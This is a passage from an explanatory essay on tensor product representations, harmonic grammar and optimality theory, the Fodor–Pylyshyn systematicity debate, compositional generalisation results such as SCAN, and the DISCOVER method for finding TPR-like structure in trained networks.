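give exactly the desired values, because every other term cancels. If many constituents have to share a few units, their vectors are no longer independent, and changing one rule changes others. Legendre and colleagues note this possibility but treat the values as independent in practice.

A theory with a number for every pair of constituents can't fit every possible pattern, because the number of possible structures grows much faster than the number of pairs as roles are added. With 100 fillers and five roles, there are ten billion ways to fill all the roles, while the formula has about 100,500 terms. A good fit is therefore more informative when there are more roles.

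Smolensky showed in *Harmonic Grammars for Formal Languages* that soft rules can also replace the rewrite rules of formal grammars, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase". His 2012 synopsis gives a simple scoring scheme. Each symbol in a tree loses 3 points, and each link that the grammar allows between a parent and a child gives 1 point to both. In the middle of a legal binary tree, each symbol has one parent and two children, so it regains the 3 points. A symbol with an illegal link regains fewer. With some adjustments for the top and bottom of the tree, legal trees score 0 and all others score less. Each term in the score involves only a single constituent or a pair, so a weight matrix can implement the scheme. *Distributed Recursive Structure Processing* extends the TPR derivation to such trees.

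This result is about which structures have the highest harmony. It covers every grammar in the Chomsky hierarchy, the standard classification of rewrite grammars. For some of these grammars, no algorithm can decide whether a string is grammatical, so the result can't guarantee that a network will find the right structure.

### Weights and rankings

Harmonic grammar led to optimality theory, which Alan Prince and Smolensky proposed in 1993 and which became influential in linguistics, especially in the study of sound patterns. Both theories compare candidate structures by the constraints they violate. Harmonic grammar adds up weighted violations, whereas optimality theory ranks the constraints and uses a lower one only to choose between candidates that tie on all the higher ones.

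Suppose candidate A breaks one constraint of weight 3, while candidate B breaks two other constraints of weight 2 each. In harmonic grammar, A scores −3 and B scores −4, so A wins. In optimality theory with the first constraint ranked highest, B wins because it satisfies that constraint, and it would still win if it broke twenty lower-ranked ones.

A real example is "it rains", which in Italian is just "piove". Smolensky describes an analysis with two constraints: every sentence must have a subject, and every word must contribute to the meaning. The "it" contributes nothing to the meaning. English ranks the first constraint higher and so includes the word, while Italian ranks the second higher and leaves it out. The second constraint still rules out "it rains it" in English, because the extra "it" adds no meaning and the sentence already has a subject. According to optimality theory, all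 languages have the same constraints and differ only in how they rank them. With n constraints there are at most n! rankings, so the theory limits how much languages can vary.

Weights can reproduce a ranking if there is a limit on how often a candidate can violate each constraint. If the limit is nine, the weights 1, 10, 100 and so on work, because nine violations at every lower level always add up to less than one violation at the next level. But the weights have to grow so steeply that, with ten constraints, the highest would be a billion times the lowest, which would be hard to achieve in a network with noisy or imprecise connections. If there is no limit on violations, no finite set of weights works. The weights 3, 2 and 2 from the example above don't correspond to any ranking, because two violations with weight 2 outweigh one with weight 3.

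Harmony explains why a network might have a grammar of competing constraints, but not why those constraints should be strictly ranked. Strict ranking is a further claim about human languages, and it would be less plausible if linguists found many cases where weaker constraints jointly overrule a stronger one.

Researchers still use both versions. *A Modular Architecture for Typologically Controlled Lexicon Generation* (2026) implements strict rankings, rankings with random noise, and weighted constraints to generate artificial vocabularies. It also includes maximum entropy grammar, which makes each candidate's probability proportional to e raised to its weighted score, or harmony. In the example with scores of −3 and −4, A gets 73% and B 27%. This formula is the settling distribution with T = 1.

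### A test on French verbs

The first linguistic application of harmonic grammar was to French verbs that take no object. The subjects of some of these verbs behave like direct objects. French speakers accept "la glace est facile à faire fondre" (ice is easy to make melt), but not "les étudiants sont faciles à faire travailler" (the students are easy to make work). Linguists explain this by treating the ice as an object of "melt" at a deeper level of structure, and the students as a subject of "work" at both levels. But many French verbs pass some tests for a deep object and fail others.

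In a companion paper to their derivation, Legendre and colleagues applied four such tests to 143 verbs. They combined the verbs with different kinds of subject to get 190 pairs, which made 760 sentence types across the four tests. Several French speakers, including Legendre, judged each type on a five-point scale. The standard syntactic account explained the pattern for about half the verbs, and the simple rules about meaning that linguists had proposed for other languages did not work for French.

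Their model treats each sentence as having four constituents: the test it appears in, the verb, the verb's single argument, and a deep role of either subject or object. The deep role is not visible in the sentence, so the model picks whichever one gives higher harmony and then converts the total harmony into a predicted judgement. Of its 175 weights, 143 record how strongly each verb leans towards a deep subject or a deep object. The other 32 are general soft rules about, for example, whether the argument acts deliberately or whether the verb describes an event with an endpoint. A separate weight for every pairing of a verb with a test would have required 572 weights for the pairings alone.

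After training, the best version of the model correctly classified all but two of the 760 sentence types as acceptable or unacceptable. For 64 of the rest, its score was off by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst version made 9 large errors and 120 small ones.

This is a good fit, but the authors counted errors on the training sentences. Each verb also had its own weight, fitted to only about five judgements on average. A single number can't produce every pattern of judgements across four tests, so the fit isn't trivial, but predictions for new sentences would have been much stronger evidence. The solutions were also fragile. To reach a typical total of +1.5, the model might add positive contributions of 32.5 and negative ones of −31.0, so a small change in one of them could reverse the predicted judgement.

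The experiment also provides little evidence about TPRs in particular. The researchers derived the model from a hypothetical network with distributed representations, but they never built that network. They trained a small network with one unit per verb and one per feature, which represents the rules directly. They did not present the training as a model of how children learn French, because it relied on sentences marked as unacceptable. The study does support the claim that weighted soft rules can describe an untidy piece of grammar.

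### One architecture at three levels

In *The Harmonic Mind* (2006), Smolensky and Géraldine Legendre combined these ideas into a general theory of the mind, the integrated connectionist/symbolic architecture. It describes a single system at three levels. The lowest level has only units and connections. The middle level has vectors and operations on them, including TPRs and harmony. The highest level has symbols, trees and grammars, and describes what the system computes, while the units carry out the computation.

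The mind consists of several modules in this theory, for example for spelling, sound and meaning, and each module has its own TPR. A module receives an input vector ι from the others, and its state s has to satisfy two demands: stay close to the input and obey the module's own grammar. For the simplest, linear units, Smolensky defines total harmony as

$$H(s)=\tfrac12\,s^{\top}Ws+s\cdot\iota-\tfrac12\lVert s\rVert^2$$

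The last two terms equal −½‖s − ι‖² plus a constant, so they reduce harmony in proportion to the squared distance between state and input. The network changes its state at the rate Ws + ι − s. This vector points in the direction in which harmony rises fastest, so the earlier conclusion about settling also holds for continuous activations.

When activations are continuous, however, the pattern with the highest harmony may not encode any symbolic structure. Suppose we change the agreement network's two weights from −2 to −0.5, so that harmony has a maximum, and give it the ungrammatical "dog bark", (1, 0, 1, 1), as input. It settles at about (0.67, −0.67, 1.33, 0.67), a compromise between the input and the grammar that encodes neither "dog barks" nor "dogs bark". Unbinding this vector gives a subject that is 1.33 parts singular and 0.67 parts plural, and a verb that is 0.67 parts plural and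 minus 0.67 parts singular.

Smolensky's solution is a second process, called quantization, that pulls the state towards the nearest vector that encodes a symbolic structure. At first the network mostly maximises harmony, with a lot of randomness. Over time the randomness decreases and quantization becomes dominant, which forces the network to choose one symbolic structure. In simulations of simple language tasks, this reliably produced the best structure if the process was slow enough. If it was too fast, the network made errors, but the result was still a symbolic structure, usually similar to the correct answer and rarely ungrammatical, as in human speech errors. Smolensky had no proof that the combined process works in general.

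### Partly active symbols

Gradient symbolic computation, which grew out of this work, treats some of these blends as useful. Smolensky, in *Grammatical Theory with Gradient Symbol Structures*, describes partly active symbols that occupy blends of positions in a structure. A TPR can represent this without any change to the formula. In French, the final t of "petit" is silent in "petit copain" but audible in "petit ami", where it sounds like the start of the second word. A linguist who has to give the t one position must choose between the end of "petit" and the beginning of "ami". A gradient representation could include it in both, for example as

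$$0.6\;t\otimes r_{\text{end of petit}}+0.4\;t\otimes r_{\text{start of ami}}$$

where the two activities are invented for illustration. Each partly active symbol counts towards a constraint in proportion to its activity, so a grammar of weighted constraints can still score the whole. Smolensky and Goldrick, in *Symbolic Representations in French Liaison*, analyse the French pattern with a probabilistic harmonic grammar over representations of this kind. They work only at the level of symbols and constraints, however, so their analysis does not test whether a network would produce the right activities.

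Partial activity also gives the theory more freedom, because a linguist can adjust the activity of each symbol as well as the weight of each constraint. With enough adjustable numbers, the theory could fit almost any set of judgements. The idea is most convincing when the same activities also explain several facts they were not chosen to fit.

### Does any of this describe a language model?

Recent work uses these ideas more than it tests them. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) objects that harmony theory and related theories give each constraint a fixed weight, and proposes that a violated constraint should gain strength until the system satisfies it. In the example with candidates A and B, the weight of the violated constraint could then grow from 3 to more than 4 and reverse the result. *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026) discusses an experiment that built a linguistic theory of syllables into a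 neural network. Certain syllables that are impossible under the theory were only improbable in the network. This could be evidence that the grammar itself is graded, or the discrete theory could be an idealised description of a graded system, much as in the three-level architecture. Either way, the researchers had optimised the network to follow the theory, so its behaviour doesn't show that networks develop such grammars by themselves.

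The whole approach is limited by its reliance on hand-built parts. In all the cases above, people chose the fillers, the roles and the kinds of constraint. They also either set the weights by hand or fitted them in a model that already had a unit for each feature.

Transformers are a poor match for the settling theorem. A transformer passes each input through its layers once, in a fixed order, and each layer usually has different weights. Those weights need not be symmetric, and the activations at earlier positions do not change as the model generates new text. Legendre and colleagues pointed out that harmony also rises with each update in some networks without feedback, so a transformer could in principle do something similar. But someone would have to find a suitable harmony function and show that the layers increase it.

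In *Neurocompositional computing* (2022), Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues count transformers as a limited first generation of systems that combine continuous vectors with compositional structure. In their view, attention links the words of a sentence into a kind of graph in each layer, but the graph is lost after that layer uses it, because no activation encodes it for later layers. Their argument is about what a transformer's design provides, so it leaves open whether training leads transformers to encode structure in their activations anyway.

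A language model also computes each probability by raising e to a score, but we can write any set of positive probabilities that way by taking logarithms. Treating the scores as harmony values therefore has content only if each score is also a sum of a limited number of terms over constituents and pairs of constituents. To test that, a researcher could estimate the terms from some sentences and use them to predict the model's scores for new combinations of the same parts. Success would support a weighted grammar as a description of the model's behaviour, but showing that the model computes its scores from those constituents would require causal interventions on its activations.

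## Can such networks explain systematic thought?

A network that uses TPRs can represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". But this doesn't explain why anyone who can think one can also think the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks either fail to explain this or explain it only by implementing a classical symbol system. Their argument works well against networks that give every thought its own unstructured unit. It is weaker against TPRs, because it relies on a disputed idea of what a part is and sets a standard of explanation that symbol systems don't clearly meet either. Experiments since 2018 suggest that how systematic a network is depends heavily on its training.

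### The 1988 argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system classical if its complex representations have compositional structure and its processes respond to that structure. For example, a classical system can have a single rule that turns anything of the form P&Q into P, however complicated P is. They take the constituents of a representation to be literal parts of it. If a machine writes "A&B" on its tape, the "A" is a physical part of that expression.

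They contrast this with a network in which a node that stands for A&B activates another that stands for A. The network draws the same inference, but no part of the A&B node means A. A researcher's label for the node has parts, but the network would run the same way with any other label. Spreading the node over many units would not help by itself, because the pieces of an activation pattern need not mean anything.

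Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. Thought is systematic: whoever can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is a general fact about minds, so a theory of how minds work should explain it.
3. Classical systems explain it, because the representations of both thoughts have the same constituents and the same processes apply to both.
4. A neural network either has classical constituents and processes that respond to them, or it does not.
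5. If it does not, it fails to explain systematicity, because it could just as easily have had one thought without the other.
6. If it does, it implements a classical system and is not an alternative to one.
7. Neural networks therefore offer no alternative explanation of systematicity.

*Systematicity redux* (2009) presents the challenge as a dilemma of this kind. If networks implemented classical processes, they would still explain how a brain carries out those processes, as circuit diagrams explain how a computer runs a program, but they would not replace the classical theory.

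Fodor and Pylyshyn support the claim that networks without constituents allow gaps by describing some strange but possible minds. One could infer P from a conjunction with one, three or five parts, but not from one with two, four or six. Another could draw the inference only from premises it acquired on a Tuesday. A network of unstructured nodes could have either gap, because each inference depends on its own connection. Real minds don't seem to have such gaps. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position.

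Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the claim to animals. An unsystematic animal might learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, yet be unable to learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger. They are "prepared to bet" that animals are not usually like this, but acknowledge it is an empirical question.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, object that Fodor and Pylyshyn's critique assumes connectionists reject structured representations, when many had tried to build them into networks. This is a good objection to the claim that networks in general lack structure, but it leaves the dilemma in place, because Fodor and Pylyshyn can reply that a network with structured representations merely implements a classical architecture.

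### Can a superposed constituent cause anything?

Smolensky tried to avoid both sides of the dilemma. An early version of his reply allowed constituents to vary with context. Subtracting the representation of a can without coffee from that of a can with coffee leaves a representation of coffee, but it differs from the one we would get by doing the same with a man. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that reasoning needs constituents that stay the same. For example, if turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid only if "slower than" contributes the same relation each time, and they argued that no one had said how similar, or in what way, varying constituents would have to be to support it.

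TPRs don't have this problem, because a filler has the same vector in every role. Their constituents are superposed, or added together in one vector. *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (Fodor and McLaughlin 1991, first published in 1990) argues that such constituents cannot play the causal role of classical ones. A classical constituent is tokened, or physically present, whenever the whole is, so it can affect what happens next. When a network produces a TPR, it produces only the sum. The vectors that make up the sum need not occur anywhere in the network, and if they don't, they cannot affect what happens next.

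The transformed code for two-letter strings, in which neither number stands for a single letter, is a useful test of this argument. Suppose a unit in the next layer receives the two numbers x and y and computes 3x + y:

| String | Vector | 3x + y |
|---|---|---|
| AA | (−3, 4.5) | −4.5 |
| AB | (−4, 7.5) | −4.5 |
| BA | (−1, 5.5) | 2.5 |
| BB | (−2, 8.5) | 2.5 |

If the unit fires whenever the result is above zero, it fires when the first letter is B and not when it is A, whatever the second letter is. If a cause is something that makes this kind of difference, then the first letter is a cause, even though the letter is not itself a part of the vector.

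A defender of Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that only the two numbers cause the network's behaviour, and that "B in first position" is just our description of a set of vectors. But a similar reply would threaten classical symbols, since the voltages in a computer's memory cause its behaviour. A symbol in a conventional computer does occupy certain memory cells, so we can identify it with the voltages in them, whereas a superposed constituent has no cells of its own. Fodor and McLaughlin are therefore right that the constituent is not a separate physical part, but it doesn't follow that the network's behaviour cannot depend on it.

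They have a point about single vectors. We can write (−1, 5.5) as a sum in infinitely many ways, and we can't tell from the vector alone which sum corresponds to B and A. That depends on how the network produces such vectors and how later units respond when they change. Whether a vector has constituents therefore depends on the network around it, and in a trained network only causal interventions can show that later units respond to those constituents.

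The same point applies to harmony. Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguish classical systems from those that run on mechanisms "such as energy minimization", which they say do not respond to the structure of representations. But minimising energy is the same as maximising harmony. The harmony of a TPR depends on its constituents, so a settling network can respond to those constituents even though each unit only adds up its inputs.

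Smolensky later accepted part of the criticism. In his 2012 synopsis, he says the network computes a function that we can describe precisely with symbols, but it doesn't go through the steps of a symbolic algorithm. On this view, constituents explain which output follows from which input, and activation values explain how the network computes that output.

Replying to an earlier version of this view, *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (Fodor, 1997) took Smolensky to be saying that mental representations are vectors that encode classical trees. This is a fair description, and it raises the question of why the structure of the trees should explain anything if the network contains only vectors. The best answer is that the weights make the network process vectors for similar trees in similar ways. This is a physical fact about the network, but it depends on the weights,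 and using tensor product representations does not guarantee it.

### Do the parts have to be inside the whole?

Fodor and McLaughlin assume that real constituents have to be physically present in the whole. Van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, argues that this is true of only one kind of compositionality, which he calls concatenative, where every complex expression physically contains its constituents, as "(P&Q)" contains "P". Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable processes for building an expression from its constituents and taking it apart again.

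His example is Gödel numbering, which gives each formula of logic its own whole number. If the number for "not" is 3 and the number for P is 5, then "not P" could be

$$2^3 \times 3^5 = 1944$$

Van Gelder sums up the connectionist position in a slogan: "representations of structure need not be structured representations". For example, anyone can recover the 3 and the 5 by factorising 1944 as 2³ × 3⁵, but the written numeral "1944" does not contain a 5. As he notes, every printed 5 has a flat top, and nothing in "1944" does.

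TPRs with independent roles are functionally compositional, because binding and addition build them and unbinding takes them apart. Van Gelder thinks classical theorists would give up too much if they replied that this is only an implementation detail and that the system is classical at the level that matters. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that the structure of a classical representation must correspond to physical structure in the brain, and they use this correspondence to explain how the representation's parts affect behaviour.

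Their own definition shows how close the two positions are. They require a mapping F from expressions to brain states such that

$$F[P\&Q] = B(F[P], F[Q])$$

where B is the same at every level of nesting. A TPR of a tree satisfies this equation if B binds one state to the role "left child" and the other to "right child" and adds the results. Fodor and Pylyshyn, however, describe B as a physical relation between two brain states, and a relation can hold only between things that both exist. In a TPR, B is an operation that produces a new state, and the original two do not have to persist. The dispute is about whether they must.

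Systematicity does not seem to require this. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's own account, explaining it takes structurally similar representations, and processes that respond to those similarities. Van Gelder points out that vectors can be similar in a way that reflects how the network built them, so networks can supply such representations. He also admits that in 1989 connectionists had hardly begun to develop the processes, and that the strongest argument for the classical view was that such processes might never work for the full complexity of human thought. Chalmers reported a small success in *Syntactic Transformations on Distributed Representations* (1990). He trained a network to turn the vectors for active sentences into the vectors for passive ones without extracting the words, and it also worked for sentences outside its training set.

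Such results did not settle the argument. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several models offered as answers to the 1988 challenge and says it was generally unclear whether they met it. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* holds that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that the alleged counterexamples, including Smolensky's and van Gelder's, do not refute their conclusion.

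Part of this disagreement is about the word "classical". If a classical system must physically contain its constituents, then a network that uses TPRs is not classical, and the claim that having constituents makes it an implementation of a classical system is false. If a classical system only needs compositional structure and processes that respond to it, then the network is classical, and Fodor and Pylyshyn are right by definition. But they would then have to drop their claim about physical parts, which was their theory's most specific claim about the brain.

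### Permitting systematicity and explaining it

A more difficult objection applies whatever counts as a part. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a connectionist who builds a node for "the girl loves John" into every network that has one for "John loves the girl". Such networks would be systematic, but only because someone had chosen to make them so. They argue that a theory also has to specify a mechanism that makes minds systematic. Fodor and McLaughlin argue more strongly that if it is a law that thought is systematic, the theory should entail systematicity rather than merely allow it.

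TPRs go some way towards such a mechanism. With subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1), the matrix

$$R=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\1&-1\end{bmatrix}$$

turns the subject vector into the object vector and the object vector into the subject vector. To turn "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats", a network can apply R to the role in every filler-role pair and leave the fillers alone:

$$(I\otimes R)(f\otimes r)=f\otimes (Rr)$$

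Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged. Since the operation does the same thing whatever f is, a network with these weights that swaps cats and dogs correctly must also swap lions and mice correctly. Smolensky proves that a class of functions on trees has a similar form, in which a small matrix specifies the function and an identity matrix extends it across the tree.

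However, the weights need not have this form. If fillers have 100 numbers and roles have two, a matrix that acts on the whole TPR has 200 × 200 = 40,000 weights, while R has four. Nearly all settings of those 40,000 weights treat different fillers differently. As long as the filler vectors are independent, some settings swap cats and dogs perfectly but turn lions and mice into nonsense. So TPRs make systematicity possible and give it a simple mathematical form, but they don't explain why a network would have the right weights.

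The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa developed this objection in *The Systematicity Arguments* (2003) and applied it to both sides. He compares the problem to one in astronomy. Mars appears to move backwards only when it is opposite the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy's theory, with the Earth at the centre, could fit this by setting the motions of Mars and the Sun to match. In Copernicus's theory, the pattern follows from the arrangement of the planets, because Mars appears to move backwards when the Earth overtakes it. By this standard, an explanation should not depend on an extra assumption whose only support is that it gives the right result.

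Classical systems seem to need such an assumption too. Consider a grammar with three rules:

- A sentence consists of an A, the word "loves" and a B.
- The only A is "John".
- The only B is "Mary".

This grammar produces "John loves Mary" and nothing else. The sentence has constituents, its meaning can depend on them in the usual way, and a system could have inference rules that respond to its structure. But a mind that thought in this language could not think that Mary loves John. To exclude such minds, the classical theorist has to add that "John" and "Mary" belong to the same category and that either position can take any member of that category.

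Fodor and Pylyshyn make this assumption when they explain the systematicity of English. They suppose that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases and that a noun phrase can go on either side of the verb. They also cite evidence that children never go through a stage where noun phrases have different internal structure in subject and object position. This evidence supports the assumption about human language, but it is a finding about children and doesn't follow from having constituents.

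The classical theory still has an advantage over networks with a separate node for each thought. With 100 names, there are 4,950 pairs such as "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". A network of unstructured nodes needs a separate assumption for each pair, while the classical theory needs only one general assumption about categories. But a network that uses TPRs also needs only one assumption, that its weights work the same way for all fillers. The classical theory therefore has no clear advantage over such a network if the two are judged by the number of extra assumptions they need.

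On either view, the missing explanation might come from learning or evolution. Fodor and Pylyshyn ask how nature produces only systematic minds, and the answer could involve the conditions in which minds develop as well as their architecture. We can test this in artificial networks by changing what they learn from.

### SCAN and the failures of 2018

Systematicity in a network's behaviour is usually called compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Smolensky and colleagues illustrate it with the task of copying a list of five digits. A network that has learned to copy a 4 in most positions should also be able to copy a 4 in a position where it has never seen one. They accept much of the 1988 criticism as a description of twentieth-century networks, which could generalise from "lock" to the similar word "fasten" but not to the new combination "lockable".

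The best-known test is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). It contains 20,910 simple commands, each paired with the sequence of actions that carries it out. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "walk left" becomes a left turn followed by WALK. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time, and tested them on different kinds of new commands.

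When the commands were divided at random into training and test sets, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. In another experiment, the training set included "jump" only on its own, along with many combinations of the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "look left and run". When the networks were tested on commands such as "jump twice", the best one got 1.2% right. Networks trained on commands that need at most 22 actions were also tested on commands that need 24 or more, and the best one got 20.8% right.

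This was close to the gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted, since the networks had learned "jump" and "twice" but failed on "jump twice". Networks scored much higher, about 90%, on a similar test with "turn left". The left-turn action also occurs in the output for commands such as "walk left", so these networks had already produced it in many combinations. Performance depended heavily on what an action had been combined with during training.

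Later results support this explanation. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022), Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues made simple changes to the training data, such as adding more basic commands, and standard networks then solved the "jump" problem almost perfectly. When the data contain only four verbs, memorising what to do with each is a reasonable solution, and little in the data favours learning "verb" as a general category. The 2018 failures therefore don't establish a general limit on what neural networks can learn, because they depended on what those networks learned from those data.

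### Training a network to be systematic

Lake and Baroni took this further in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), which they presented as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. They first gave 25 people a small invented language in which words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. For example, if "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. The participants saw 14 examples and then had to interpret ten new instructions. Their answers agreed with the rules 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% when they had to be longer than any in the examples. Many of their mistakes followed simple patterns, such as giving one circle for each word.

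The researchers then trained a transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 small tasks of the same kind. Each task had its own random rules, so a word that meant "red" in one could mean "three times" in another. The network therefore had to work out each language from its examples instead of memorising meanings. The training answers also included some mistakes of the kinds people make. On the language the participants had seen, which was not in its training set, the network followed the rules 82.4% of the time, and 77.8% of the time for longer answers.

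A version of the method also reduced errors on the "jump" test in SCAN to below 1%. But it got every command wrong in the SCAN test with longer action sequences, and failed on sentences with new and more deeply nested structures. The network had learned to put new words into familiar kinds of structure, but not to build larger structures than those it was trained on. Building larger structures is closer to productivity than to systematicity.

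If the 1988 challenge was the claim that a standard network cannot behave systematically unless someone builds symbols into it, this result refutes it. A classical theorist could still object that the researchers only built systematicity into the training tasks instead of the architecture, by choosing tasks that reward systematic answers. The objection has some force, because training on 100,000 artificial languages is very different from how children learn language. But people also spend years with a language in which most words occur in many combinations. If this kind of experience is enough to make networks systematic, learning from it is a candidate for the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for.

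### Language models

Large language models are trained on far more varied combinations than any network in these experiments. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and colleagues gave a language model the SCAN test with longer action sequences. The model got 99.7% right when the examples in its prompt divided a command into simpler ones and then solved these in order, compared with about 16% when the prompt used ordinary step-by-step examples.

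Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that hardly anyone can understand "the man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", but they attribute this to limited memory rather than a lack of grammatical knowledge, partly because people do better with more time or with pencil and paper. Writing out intermediate steps is the equivalent for a language model, so the same reasoning suggests that the model had an ability that the ordinary prompt did not bring out. The comparison isn't perfect, because the better prompt also showed the model how to take a command apart. SCAN has also been public since 2018, so a high score could partly reflect memorization.

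Tests published in 2025 found both successes and failures. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug trained ordinary networks on families of tasks built from shared parts. Larger networks with more data generalised to new combinations, provided the training tasks covered enough of the possibilities. This fits the history of SCAN, where more varied training data solved a problem that had seemed to come from the networks' architecture.

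The failures occurred mostly with unfamiliar material. In *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4 on Turkish and Finnish, where a word can consist of a root and a long series of endings. The models had particular trouble with invented roots, and their accuracy fell sharply as words had more endings. *Compositional-ARC*, by Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, tests whether models can combine geometric operations, such as moving and rotating a shape, after seeing examples of each operation separately. A network with 5.7 million weights, trained by Lake and Baroni's method, did much better than the language models GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

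Those language models are several generations old by late 2026, so their failures don't show that current models would fail. Unlike the language models, the small network had also trained specifically on tasks of this kind. Still, the results show that fluent language and good performance on familiar tasks did not guarantee systematic behaviour everywhere. The models often could not add familiar Turkish endings to an invented root, which a native speaker can do.

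### Which premises the experiments affect

Whether thought is systematic is an empirical question, and the experiment with coloured circles supports a moderate version of the claim that it is. Most people could combine new words correctly after a few examples, but about a fifth of their answers broke the rules. These errors don't count against the claim if they were lapses of attention or memory, but if people sometimes rely on simpler strategies that ignore structure, a theory that treats thought as perfectly systematic would be wrong about them. Fodor and Pylyshyn's conjecture about animals needs separate evidence.

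The claims that classical systems explain systematicity and that any network with constituents merely implements a classical system are mostly conceptual. They depend on two questions that SCAN scores cannot settle: how much a theory can assume and still be an explanation, and whether a constituent must be physically present in the whole representation.

The claim that networks without constituents fail to explain systematicity is harder to classify. A network that behaved systematically across a wide range of tasks and had no constituents at all would count against it. But a systematic network may have learned superposed constituents, in which case its success is not evidence against the claim. Redhardt and colleagues found some evidence of such constituents: when their networks generalised, a linear probe could recover the parts of the task from the activations. A probe can't show that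 the networks used those parts, however. Testing the claim therefore requires finding out what is in the activations of a systematic network and whether its behaviour depends on it.

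## Do small networks learn this structure on their own?

Small networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters develop encodings very close to TPRs, although nobody built TPRs into them. Researchers found this with a method called DISCOVER, which replaces a network's encoding with a fitted TPR and checks whether the network still gives the right output. A good fit doesn't show whether the network binds letters to positions or just has an unrelated vector for every letter in every position. A harder version of the test favours binding in nearly all of these networks. It is much less clear why training produces these encodings.

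### Replacing an encoding with an equation

DISCOVER, short for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations", applies most directly to a network with an encoder, which turns the input into a vector, and a decoder, which turns that vector into the output. McCoy and colleagues explain the method with a network that reverses lists, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. Because the decoder receives only the encoder's vector, that vector must contain information about which letters are in the list and where they are if the network reverses new lists correctly.

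The method has four steps:

1. Train the network and freeze its weights.
2. Choose a role scheme, which is a hypothesis about the positions the network uses.
3. Fit a linearly transformed TPR, W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b, by adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the results are as close as possible to the encoder's own vectors.
4. Give the fitted vectors for new lists to the frozen decoder, and count how often it produces the whole output correctly. This proportion is the approximation accuracy.

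The decoder never trains on the fitted vectors. If it still works, a single equation has replaced the entire encoder.

McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes. For the list Q M Z C, they assign these roles:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Roles in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 6 |
| Right-to-left | 4th from end | 3rd from end | 2nd from end | last | 6 |
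| Two-sided | 1st, 4th from end | 2nd, 3rd from end | 3rd, 2nd from end | 4th, last | 21 |
| Neighbours | start_M | Q_Z | M_C | Z_end | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

The totals are for lists of up to six letters. A bag of words records which items occur and how often, but not their order, so it represents the hypothesis that the network encodes no structure.

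A fit of this kind can easily fail. With left-to-right roles, for example, every TPR satisfies

$$T(\text{QMZ})-T(\text{QS})+T(\text{VS})=T(\text{VMZ})$$

because the terms for Q and S cancel. Nothing forces a trained encoder to obey this equation. There are about 321 million lists of one to six letters, and a left-to-right TPR has to build all their vectors from b and just 26 × 6 = 156 vectors for letter-position pairs.

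A set of roles can fit well and still be more detailed than the roles the network uses. Two-sided roles include the left-to-right position, so they would also fit a network that used only left-to-right positions. A good fit is also weak evidence about which binding operation the network uses.

### Digits, sentences and commands

The first paper to use the method, *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations*, applied it to recurrent networks that had learned to reproduce sequences of digits. For networks that read from left to right, two-sided roles gave an approximation accuracy above 99%, left-to-right roles 87%, and right-to-left roles 11%. Other networks processed the digits in the order given by a tree, and only roles based on tree positions fitted them well. No scheme fitted the networks that read in both directions. These networks reproduced only 83% of the sequences correctly,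 so they may not have had a reliable way to encode order.

The results for sentences were much weaker. The paper tested four sentence encoders of the time. These had no suitable decoders, so the researchers trained classifiers on the original encodings and measured how often a classifier gave the same answer for the fitted vector as for the original. For judging sentiment, paraphrase or similarity, a bag of words did about as well as any other scheme. Structure helped more for deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. For SPINN, an encoder that uses parse trees, agreement rose from 58% with a bag of words to 76% with tree positions. Every scheme fitted Skip-thought, another of the encoders, badly.

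A sentiment classifier might ignore word order even if the encoding contains it, so these tests could underestimate structure. But the distances between the fitted and original vectors, which don't depend on a classifier, also differed little between most role schemes. The paper suggests that the encoders had a bag of words plus some incomplete information about structure, but notes that they may have used roles that nobody tested.

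A wrong guess about roles can make a structured network look unstructured. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019), Soulos, McCoy and colleagues therefore trained a second network to choose the roles. It gives each word a weighted mixture of up to 50 role vectors, with a penalty that discourages mixing. They used it to analyse a recurrent network trained on SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice". The recurrent network got 98.47% of the test commands right on a random split. The learned roles reached an approximation accuracy of 94.83%, compared with 44% for neighbour roles, the best hand-made scheme.

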